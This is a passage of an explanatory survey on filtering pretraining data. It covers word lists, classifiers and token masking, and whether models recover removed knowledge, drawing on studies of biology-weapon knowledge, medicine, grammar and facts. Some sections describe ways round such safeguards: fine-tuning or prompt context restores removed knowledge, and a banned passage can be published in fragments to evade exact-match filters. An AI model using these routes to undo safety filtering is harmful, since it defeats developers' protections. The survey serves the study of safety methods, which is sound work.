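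Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that set up their own websites when Reddit restricted or banned them: The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. The number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 in The_Donald and from about 18,000 to 2,300 in Incels. Fewer newcomers joined either community. Members of The_Donald became more hostile after the move, but most of the changes in what members of Incels wrote were not statistically significant.

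For someone building a training corpus, the amount of text matters more than the number of people writing it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in posts, but the totals were close. The communities produced about 3.3 million posts and comments on Reddit in the 120 days before they moved, and about 3.1 million on their own sites in the 120 days after. The people who moved had already been unusually active. A developer who collected text from the whole web could therefore have found nearly as much from these communities after the moves as before, but on different sites.

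### What a word list misses

Platforms have usually removed some unwanted posts before a developer collects the text. If they search by words, they remove a larger share of the plainly worded posts than of the reworded ones, so substitutes become more common in what remains. For example, a platform might have 1,000 abusive posts, of which 800 contain listed words and 200 use substitutes. If it deletes 720 of the plainly worded posts and 20 of the reworded ones, 260 posts remain, and 180 of them use substitutes. A developer's list of the same words would have caught 80% of the original posts, but it catches only 31% of those that remain.

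In the Instagram study, 17 tags had about 40 variants each, almost 700 in all, and all of these variants were in use by the end of 2014. A developer who listed only the original tags after that would, from the first day, miss every variant that doesn't contain one of them.

The list then becomes less useful over time. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes how people invent new variants or take over harmless words when platforms ban the existing variants as well. A study of such posts can take more than a year or two to appear, and by then people may have stopped using the terms it lists.

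Writers sometimes avoid a word that nobody has banned. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that researchers used "delve" less in scientific papers once it became known as a sign of AI writing, while other words that language models favour kept becoming more common. Anyone who measured AI-assisted writing by counting "delve" would have concluded that it was declining.

Adding new terms to the filter helps, but many of them, like "special", would also make it remove unrelated text. Of the 129 euphemistic phrases that Gavidia and colleagues found in web text, 58, including "between jobs", were also used literally.

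## Choosing what to delete: words, tokens or whole documents

Anyone who filters by words has to decide which strings to look for and how much text to delete when they find one. Deleting more text removes more of the context a model could learn from, but also more harmless writing. Developers began with short lists of rude words and have since tried much longer lists, classifiers, and filters that work on single tokens.

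### Early word lists

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of web pages that Google researchers described in 2020 and used to train a model called T5. They left out every page, however long, that contained even one word from a list of obscene terms from the image library Shutterstock.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the corpus, and Ngo and colleagues cite it as showing that word lists remove a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. Ngo and colleagues based their own list on a published list of bad words, which they edited so that it would not delete pages for mentioning identities such as "Asian" or "Canadian".

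They then looked for harmful documents that the list had missed. They wrote short statements typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan, and used a language model to calculate how likely each statement was to follow the opening of each document. A high probability suggested that the document expressed similar views, whatever words it used. This second filter removed a lot of text that had passed the list. Human reviewers judged 9.4% of its proposed deletions harmful, compared with 0.7% of the documents it proposed to keep. But they judged 83% of the deletions harmless, and another 6% either explained hateful views or argued against them.

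Filtering with a word list also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In a small experiment, a model trained on unfiltered text correctly predicted the last word of a passage 49% of the time, compared with 46% for a model trained on filtered text. Ngo and colleagues found the same gap after removing the test passages that contained listed words, so those passages didn't cause it.

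*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) found that filters differ in how much they delete about different groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter would delete. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people they class as post-colonial, a group that includes African Americans, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

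The C4 list mostly matched sexual words. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed by the word lists and classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Some of the gap between men and women therefore comes from the list removing sexual content, as its makers intended. A second list, drawn from a database of hate speech, removed mentions of post-colonial women most often. Its most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to".

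These percentages probably understate the losses from C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier deleted single sentences, while Google's researchers deleted whole pages. The percentages also cover only what others wrote about people with Wikipedia articles, so we can't tell from them whether a filter removes more of the text that a particular group writes.

Classifiers also differed in which sentences they marked as harmful. A profanity classifier marked only 36% of the sentences that another classifier had marked as hate speech. Quality filters were a poor substitute for either classifier. One that kept pages resembling Wikipedia removed about 15% of sentences, but it kept roughly 90% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

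### How missed text comes to dominate

A filter can seem to push a behaviour into new wording when it has only deleted the old wording, as the gambling example shows. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 encourage gambling. Of those, 9,000 use a word on the filter's list, such as "bet" or "casino", and 1,000 use only unlisted wording, such as "have a flutter". Another 45,000 documents use a listed word harmlessly, like the clinic's advice to compulsive gamblers.

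The developer deletes every document that contains a listed word, 54,000 in all. This removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents, so recall is 90%. The other 45,000 deleted documents were harmless, so precision is about 17%.

The filter misses the 1,000 documents in unlisted wording. They made up 10% of the encouragement to gamble before the filter ran, and they make up 100% of it now. Someone who compared only those percentages might conclude that gambling talk had moved into euphemism, although nobody had written any new substitutes.

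Counting documents per million measures the change more accurately. Encouragement in listed wording fell from 9,000 per million to none. Encouragement in unlisted wording rose from 1,000 per million to 1,057, because the same 1,000 documents remained in a corpus that had shrunk to 946,000. The relocated share is this rise of 57 divided by the fall of 9,000, or about 0.6%. Encouragement to gamble fell by 89% overall, from 10,000 per million to 1,057.

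A model's answers can shift more than the corpus does. In the earlier race-day example, the relocated share was a quarter because the filter had deleted most of the suggestions the model could have learned, and the model still had to suggest something. A developer therefore needs to know both what remains in the corpus and how often the trained model encourages gambling in any wording.

Reviewing the deletions with a classifier could restore many of the harmless documents. Suppose it restores 40,000 of the 45,000 harmless documents, but also wrongly restores 500 of the 9,000 that encourage gambling. Precision rises to 63% (8,500 out of 13,500), while recall falls to 85%. The corpus now contains 1,500 documents that encourage gambling, a third of which use words on the list.

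### Deleting whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tried both kinds of filter on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what they deleted from the training data.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about topics related to biological weapons, such as how viruses replicate and how laboratories modify them. The answers are not dangerous in themselves, but someone planning an attack might need that kind of knowledge. They did not test whether the models could help to make a weapon.

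To build the word list, O'Brien and colleagues started with about 15,000 scientific papers on these topics. A language model picked out technical terms that were unlikely to appear in general writing, then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also compared the papers with others on general biology, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the risk-related papers. The finished list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics".

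The strict version, called the strong filter, deleted every document that contained at least two listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining, which used 500 billion tokens of web text, and 9.4% from a final stage, which used 50 billion tokens with more scientific material.

Their weak filter was just as strict in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored nearly half of them. The researchers also tried using the classifier in both stages, and in the main stage only. Random guessing would score 25% on either of the biology tests below.

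| Filter in the main stage, then the final stage | Biology: multiple choice | Biology: options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List, then list (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, then list and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier, then the same | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier, then list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

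The filtered models scored close to chance only when they weren't shown the answer options together. In that test, O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a question and calculated the probability it assigned to each answer separately. In the ordinary test, the model was given all four options at once and could use clues in how they were written. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original questions. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but the remaining ones may still contain clues. So the multiple-choice scores probably overstate the filtered models' knowledge.

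The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had deleted exam questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap between them barely changed.

Using the list alone gave the lowest average across the two biology tests, at 29.9%, but the weak filter was only half a point behind and did better on multiple choice. That difference is too small to rank them with confidence. The table does show that the knowledge could be removed without the classifier, whose benefit was sparing harmless documents.

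The list worked largely because it deleted whole documents. When a paper about a virus contained two listed terms, deleting the paper also removed its methods, its results and the ordinary words that explained those terms.

Technical vocabulary probably also helped, because precise biological terms have few synonyms. A writer can replace "place a bet" with "have a flutter", but a particular enzyme has no everyday name. The researchers' own test of the list fits this explanation. About two-thirds of the unwanted documents were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The list still caught 98% of all the unwanted documents, so the rewriting evidently kept the technical terms when it changed the style.

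That test had two weaknesses. The model that rewrote the papers had no reason to avoid the listed terms, unlike someone trying to get a post past a moderator. Also, the web pages in the test all came from documents the list had already flagged, so the test could not reveal unwanted pages that the list had missed. The low scores of the finished models are better evidence that the list missed little of importance.

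The list achieved this recall by deleting a lot of harmless text, and its precision was 44% on the test that included web pages. Mentions of COVID-19 caused many of the mistakes. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted a news report about oil prices and an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. A developer may accept such losses when the knowledge appears in a small part of the corpus, but a list of gambling words would have to delete far more ordinary writing to remove the context as thoroughly.

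### Whether the knowledge comes back

If a filter has removed some knowledge, a little further training should not bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their finished models for 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) on the biology papers they had tried to keep out. The filtered models improved but still did noticeably worse on the biology questions than the unfiltered model.

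For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method disrupts the model's internal processing when it deals with an unwanted topic. The knowledge returned after a small amount of training on the biology papers. It also returned after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had evidently left most of the knowledge in place and blocked its use, whereas the filtered models had never learned much of it.

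The resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. Finding good training text may be harder, since the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, though that figure includes material on other subjects.

Putting the facts in the prompt is much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They could still read and use facts they had not learned in training. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore answer many questions that it could not answer alone.

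Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall results. But no combination withstood someone who both trained the model on biology papers and supplied the abstract.

The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information by adding biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This worked no better than deletion alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false papers taught the models enough of the style and vocabulary of biology to guess better. All these results concern knowledge, and filters aimed at toxic text have been less successful.

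### A better classifier can make a worse filter

A developer with enough computing power can skip the word list and have a classifier score every document. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model on labelled examples, used it to score the documents, and deleted those that scored above a chosen threshold. They drew on a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

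Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. At that threshold, the researchers found no significant loss in the other abilities they tested, including general knowledge, programming, and harmless chemistry and biology.

On the multiple-choice test in O'Brien and colleagues' study, the strong filter removed 42% of the margin above chance and the weak filter removed 50%. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but it shows that a classifier that reads every document is not necessarily a more effective filter than a word list.

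Chen and colleagues also listed names associated with these weapons and scored documents by how densely the names appeared. Adding this list to the classifier gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. They did not train a model on text filtered with the names alone, so their result does not contradict the success of the biology list.

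Their most surprising result concerned the classifier that had done best in advance. The researchers compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is high only when recall and precision are both high. The gambling list above, with 90% recall and 17% precision, would score 0.28. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model given written instructions on what to flag, scored 0.96, and the small trained classifier scored 0.94.

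Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it as a second step after the small classifier. This combination was the worst of the three filters they compared. It slightly raised the model's accuracy on weapons questions instead of lowering it.

One reason may be that the test documents were artificial. The researchers had no labelled documents from the real corpus, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmful documents answered questions about weapons, and the harmless ones answered ordinary science questions. Real web pages are messier, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the high score did not carry over to them. The same model also judged the documents it had written, which probably made the test less reliable.

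A second step that reviews only flagged documents, like the biology classifier, cannot raise recall. To estimate recall, a developer needs labelled documents from the real corpus, including some that the filter kept. Training a small model on the filtered text is a more direct test, but more expensive.

### Deleting single tokens

Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise ordinary documents. Rathi and Radford, who wanted to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology, found medical tokens in 77% of the documents in a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would therefore remove as much other text as medical text, and still leave medical passages in the remaining documents.

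Short passages can affect what a model learns. An earlier model, GPT-2, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through documents that were otherwise in English. A filter that judged whole documents would have kept nearly all of these documents.

Rathi and Radford needed examples of medical tokens to train a classifier. To get them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features that responded to medical text. Labelling single words by hand would have been slow, and a word list would not have worked because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to computers.

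They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then labelled any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. They did this to capture whole phrases, so that the filter would remove all three words of "insert the catheter", for example.

Running this on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It combined a model that read the text forwards with one that read it backwards, so it could use the words on both sides of each token. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model. A similar classifier for gambling might flag "flutter" in a racing column and ignore it in a sentence about a bird, if its training examples included the betting sense.

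The researchers then tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. In the first, a marked token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Suppose the classifier marks only "flutter" in "have a flutter on the favourite". The model isn't trained to write "flutter" there, but the word is still in its input when it predicts "favourite", so it can learn something about how people use "flutter".

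The second method also hides the token, replacing it with a blank marker. The model then cannot learn anything from the token, but it has to make sense of sentences with missing tokens. Hiding removed the knowledge more thoroughly. When the largest models were later trained on medical text, the model with hidden tokens needed about four times as much of that text to catch up with the unfiltered model as the model with only skipped tokens did.

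### How much knowledge token filtering removed

Rathi and Radford trained models of different sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted medical text. They then estimated how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted the text equally badly. It was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the largest model with hidden tokens, and about 1/30 of that used to train the largest model with whole documents deleted. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

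The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because the models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computing power and the researchers had to extrapolate the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. The figure is also based on how well a model predicts medical text, which is almost exactly what the filter was designed to prevent. The advantage over deleting documents is so large that it would probably hold under a more cautious estimate, but the ratio does not mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine.

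Tests with questions are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse in subjects unrelated to biology. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, which is close to medicine. But when the researchers compared filters of different strengths on a smaller model, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

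The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. They reported that the token-filtered models' answers were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, though the caption to their chart gives a figure of as little as a twentieth. Document filtering harmed the answers less.

Claude judged whether the answers were correct in any wording, so its judgements bear on whether filtering moved the medical knowledge into other words. The filtered models mostly gave wrong or incoherent answers. If they had lost only the usual medical terms, they could have explained an illness in everyday language. Asked how adults get botulism, one model gave the causes as "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the models talked about temperatures. They still used the word "cold", but mostly to mean low temperature.

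### Mistakes in the labels

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier's labels still differed from the sparse autoencoder's on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford switched some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Each further increase had a smaller effect.

Making the classifier stricter could partly compensate for the medical tokens it missed, but it would also remove more harmless ones. Larger models could learn most other subjects from the remaining text, although they did somewhat worse at everything. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for each token.

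A classifier that wrongly keeps one medical token in ten at random still removes most occurrences of every medical term. But one that has never learned that "flutter" can mean a bet may keep every occurrence of the word in that sense, and the model can then learn it as well as if there had been no filter. The experiment with random mistakes therefore provides little evidence about euphemisms, which a developer would need to test separately.

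When the researchers began filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they filtered from the start. A developer who finds a gap in a word list halfway through training therefore cannot expect to make up for it by filtering the rest of the data.

### What a filtered model can still recognise

A model with little medical knowledge may still be able to recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in models trained on filtered data as in the model trained on unfiltered data, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

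This made it possible to train the filtered models to refuse medical questions. After the same training, the model with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The researchers think this happens because a model trained with token filtering can learn to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material without understanding the unfamiliar part. In a further test on small models, the probe was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease when it used a filtered model's activity. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would find it harder to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

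## Whether a model can work out what was removed

A filter that missed nothing would still leave indirect evidence, such as the probability textbook and the restaurant review in the gambling example. To measure how much a model learns from such text, researchers delete every instance of something from a corpus, train a model from scratch on the rest, and test it on what they deleted. They then compare its results with those of a model trained on the full corpus. *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name.

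Grammar suits this method because a program can recognise a construction by its structure, whatever words it contains. Researchers can therefore delete nearly every instance, which is rarely possible with a topic.

### Deleting a piece of grammar

In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is closer to it. Patil and colleagues removed sentences whose subject had a phrase like "of lights" attached, then checked whether a model trained on the remaining sentences still gave "doesn't" a higher probability than "don't". They built 15 filters of this kind for a corpus of about 3 million Wikipedia sentences, and preferred filters that deleted too much over ones that deleted too little. They also cut every version of the corpus to the same number of sentences, so that filtered models would not do worse because they had less training data.

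For Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, filtering lowered accuracy on the deleted constructions by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The filtered models still chose the correct sentence 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But accuracy fell by 29 points when the training data contained no examples of a word like "ever" after "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain".

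The accuracy figures probably understate the loss. A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence even a slightly higher probability than the wrong one, and filtering usually narrowed the gap between the two. Many filters also left in sentences that closely resembled the deleted ones. The training data never had "of lights" attached to a subject, but it still included similar phrases attached to objects.

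Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, traced models' knowledge of one rare construction to related constructions. The rare construction puts "a" before a plural, as in "a beautiful five days", and appeared in only 2,448 sentences of their 100-million-word corpus. Models trained on the full corpus preferred the correct phrase to all four of its garbled versions 70% of the time, and models trained without those sentences did so 47% of the time. Guessing would score about 6%, so the filtered models kept nearly two-thirds of the full models' margin above chance.

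Misra and Mahowald might have missed a few of the phrases they meant to delete. To test whether that mattered, they assumed they had missed 300 and added 300 phrases with scrambled word order to the corpus. If 300 examples were enough to teach a construction, the models should have learned the scrambled one about as well as the real one. The test did not change the conclusions.

The models seem to have learned partly from sentences such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single amount. When Misra and Mahowald deleted these too, the unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting the same amount of other text had little effect.

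Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for such sentences without deciding in advance what form they would take. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a particular preference in the finished model. For each of the 15 constructions that Patil and colleagues had studied, they excluded the sentences that the filter would catch and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Training without these sentences lowered scores by a median of about 12 percentage points more than training without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

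A search by words would not have found most of this evidence. Dai and colleagues also deleted the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test, and accuracy fell less. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the models learn how "themselves" works after a long subject, though its topic was unrelated to those of the test sentences. Accuracy fell most on constructions that the models had barely learned in the first place. The researchers did not check a sample by hand, so some direct examples may also have remained after filtering.

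Broader deletion can be much more effective. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, nearly seventy times as many as Patil and colleagues used. At the two largest sizes, filtering lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of four constructions. For words like "anymore", which usually need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"), accuracy fell from 86% to 54% in the largest model.

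The difference may come from what the filters left behind. Patil and colleagues removed words like "ever" from one kind of sentence at a time, so the models could still learn about them from other kinds of sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove every sentence that used such words correctly. They also cite an experiment in which models learned to use invented words from direct examples added to the training text, but not from indirect ones.

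### Learning the form of a phrase without its meaning

The phrase "let alone" has an unusual grammar and a precise meaning. Someone who says "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested small models on both the grammar and the meaning. The models were trained on about 100 million words, and fewer than 300 sentences in that training data used the phrase.

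Three tests covered the form of "let alone", which cannot join two complete clauses, does not fit into sentences that begin "It is the blue crate", and normally needs a negation. In the test of meaning, a second sentence named the heavier crate, and the model had to assign a higher probability to the correct version. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Sentences deleted before training | Joining clauses | "It is the blue crate" | Negation | Meaning |
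|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 4.9% |
| Those with "let alone" or three similar phrases | 97.6% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 9.3% |
| The same, and those with "more than" or "less than" | 92.1% | 88.9% | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| All those with the word "let" or "alone" | 0.0% | 7.7% | 62.9% | 6.4% |

Models that had never seen "let alone" could identify where it belongs in a sentence, but even models trained on unfiltered data failed a test of its meaning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models could have worked out the meaning from indirect evidence. The test is solvable, since GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 94% when asked directly. A developer checking a filter should not assume that a model understands a term just because it uses the term grammatically.

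Scivetti and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models learned the grammar of "let alone" partly from separate uses of "let" and "alone". But the models scored 0% on a test where guessing gives 25%, which suggests that something also went wrong with the comparison. The models had never seen either word, and may have assigned them such odd probabilities that the scores are weak evidence about their grammar.

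### Deleting the sentences that support a fact

Facts are harder to delete than constructions, because a writer can imply a fact in almost any kind of sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested this, with 7,731 facts that each link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Each fact is worded in three ways, and a model passes only if it ranks the right answer first all three times, among about 30 candidates on average.

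The researchers trained one model on openly licensed text and another on Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text, which left 601 facts for the first model and 3,221 for the second. For each of these facts that a model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names, counting aliases and words such as "Polish" as matches.

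They then deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name appeared 30,000 times or more, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have removed a large part of the corpus.

Retraining on what remained lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% for the first model, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model. These drops understate the effect of the deletion because gains on some facts offset losses on others. The first model had learned about 113 facts, and its filtered version failed on 52 of them, but it also got about 30 right that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think that removing some names left less competition for others. With Warsaw gone, for instance, the model could answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital.

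On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of about 660 facts. Deletion removed between 40% and 46% of the facts it targeted. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and a narrow preference can easily flip.

Several things could explain why some facts survived. Frequent names stayed in the corpus, and a sentence about Paris and the Seine helps to place the city without mentioning France. The search may have missed unusual forms of a name. A model can also do well by favouring common answers or drawing on related facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who gave these two explanations when models got facts right even though the names involved never appeared together in any text the search matched.

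Sindlinger and colleagues also used influence functions to find the ten sentences that most affected each fact lost to deletion. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of these mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A filter that deletes only sentences stating a fact outright would therefore leave most of the text that influences the answer.

The models were weak even before filtering, and reproduced only about a fifth of the facts that their training text supported. A larger model might learn more from the remaining hints, but filtering might also remove more of what it would otherwise have learned.

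### Inferring a fact from many documents

A model can sometimes infer a fact that no single document contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means training the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples replaced a city's name with a code, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and stated the city's distance or compass direction from other cities.

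Each training example gave the distance between a hidden city and another city, without naming the hidden city or its country. The other cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added errors of up to 200 kilometres. Someone with a globe and a few of these distances could still narrow down the location. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

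GPT-3.5 seems to have made the inference during fine-tuning. A model without the fine-tuning did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt.

In another task, each example contained a single coin flip. Distinguishing a 70%-heads coin from an 80%-heads coin with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. When asked, all the models favoured 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. From this difference, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on.

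The method often failed. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so Treutlein and colleagues used famous cities in the main experiment. The models also did poorly on more complicated mathematical functions and on examples that mixed two functions without naming either.

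The task also gave the models a lot of help. Every example came with an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities, and the models had already been trained on text about Paris, so they had to connect a new label to what that earlier training covered. A model whose developer had removed most writing about a subject from its training data would have less to connect the hints to.

Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge in this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning. That judgement may not hold for today's far more capable models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability improves with scale, though the models may also differ in other ways.

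*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with work by Betley and colleagues (2025). In that work, models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could describe the behaviour, even though the examples only demonstrated it.

### Completing passages after deleting the matches

A model can reproduce a passage word for word even after a filter has deleted every exact copy from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models had memorised, meaning that a model given the first 25 tokens produced the other 25 exactly. When they deleted every exact match for these passages and trained new models from scratch, the new models still completed about 40% of them.

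Near-copies explain many of these completions. An exact match requires all 50 tokens to be the same, so a filter that deletes a licence agreement will keep a copy with a changed date or comma. The model can learn almost the whole passage from that copy. Other passages survived in shorter fragments, and some followed a pattern, such as counting, that was simple enough for a model to continue without having seen a copy.

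When Liu and colleagues deleted any stretch of text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a passage, the figure fell from 40% to about 1%. So most of the 40% came from near-copies that the original filter missed, and much less came from inference. A word list is less likely to miss near-copies of this kind, because changing a comma does not remove a listed term.

The researchers then got past such filters on purpose. They fine-tuned a model on specially made texts until it could complete six chosen passages, although none of the texts shared a long enough run of tokens with any passage to count as a match. They needed the passages to make these texts, so ordinary web text is unlikely to have this effect. But someone who wanted a model to learn a banned passage could publish it in pieces.

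### Why the biology filter succeeded

Two differences may reconcile these results with the success of O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter. That filter deleted whole documents, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues removed individual sentences and kept many that mentioned a frequent name. The biology filter also targeted knowledge that rarely appears in general writing, such as how a particular virus replicates, whereas Paris is mentioned constantly.

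A model's chance of working out what was removed may depend on how many independent texts imply it, how precise it is, and how many steps of inference it takes. This is a hypothesis based on these experiments, none of which varied all three factors.

The number of texts matters because no filter is perfect. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of catching each text that implies a fact, independently of the others. If there are ten such texts, one survives on average, and there is a 35% chance that none do. If there are 10,000, about 1,000 survive. Copies of the same page matter less, because a filter will usually catch all of them or none. Patil and colleagues' models had thousands of related sentences to learn from, while the biology questions drew on a small specialist literature.

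Vague evidence can be enough for a model to work out what was removed if the answer doesn't have to be precise. To pass a grammar test, a model only has to rate the correct sentence slightly more likely than the incorrect one. It can name a capital by choosing from a short list of famous cities, although this can fail when the right answer is less famous, as in the Ankara example. A laboratory procedure can depend on exact quantities, so a plausible guess may be useless.

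Each further step of inference gives the model another chance to go wrong. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 11% of the time. This is probably too pessimistic for a model that can reason at length before it answers, because it can check its work. Treutlein and colleagues did not allow written reasoning in their tests.

These conditions could also explain why hiding medical tokens worked so well, because it left few texts from which a model could work out precise facts.

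Some parts of a topic can be easier for a model to recover than others. In betting, a Yankee covers every combination of two or more of four selections. A model that has read this rule needs only arithmetic to find that there are six pairs, four triples and one set of four, or eleven bets. But it can't use arithmetic to work out that people call this bet a Yankee, so a filter that deleted every definition would probably keep it from learning what the name means. The idea of staking money on a horse is much harder to remove, because it appears in many novels, news reports and probability exercises.

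## Traits carried by text that never mentions them

The hints that let a model recover a deleted fact are usually related to it. A racing report is related to betting, and a list of distances narrows down where a city is. But a model can also pick up a preference from lists of numbers written by a model that has that preference. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

### Owls and numbers

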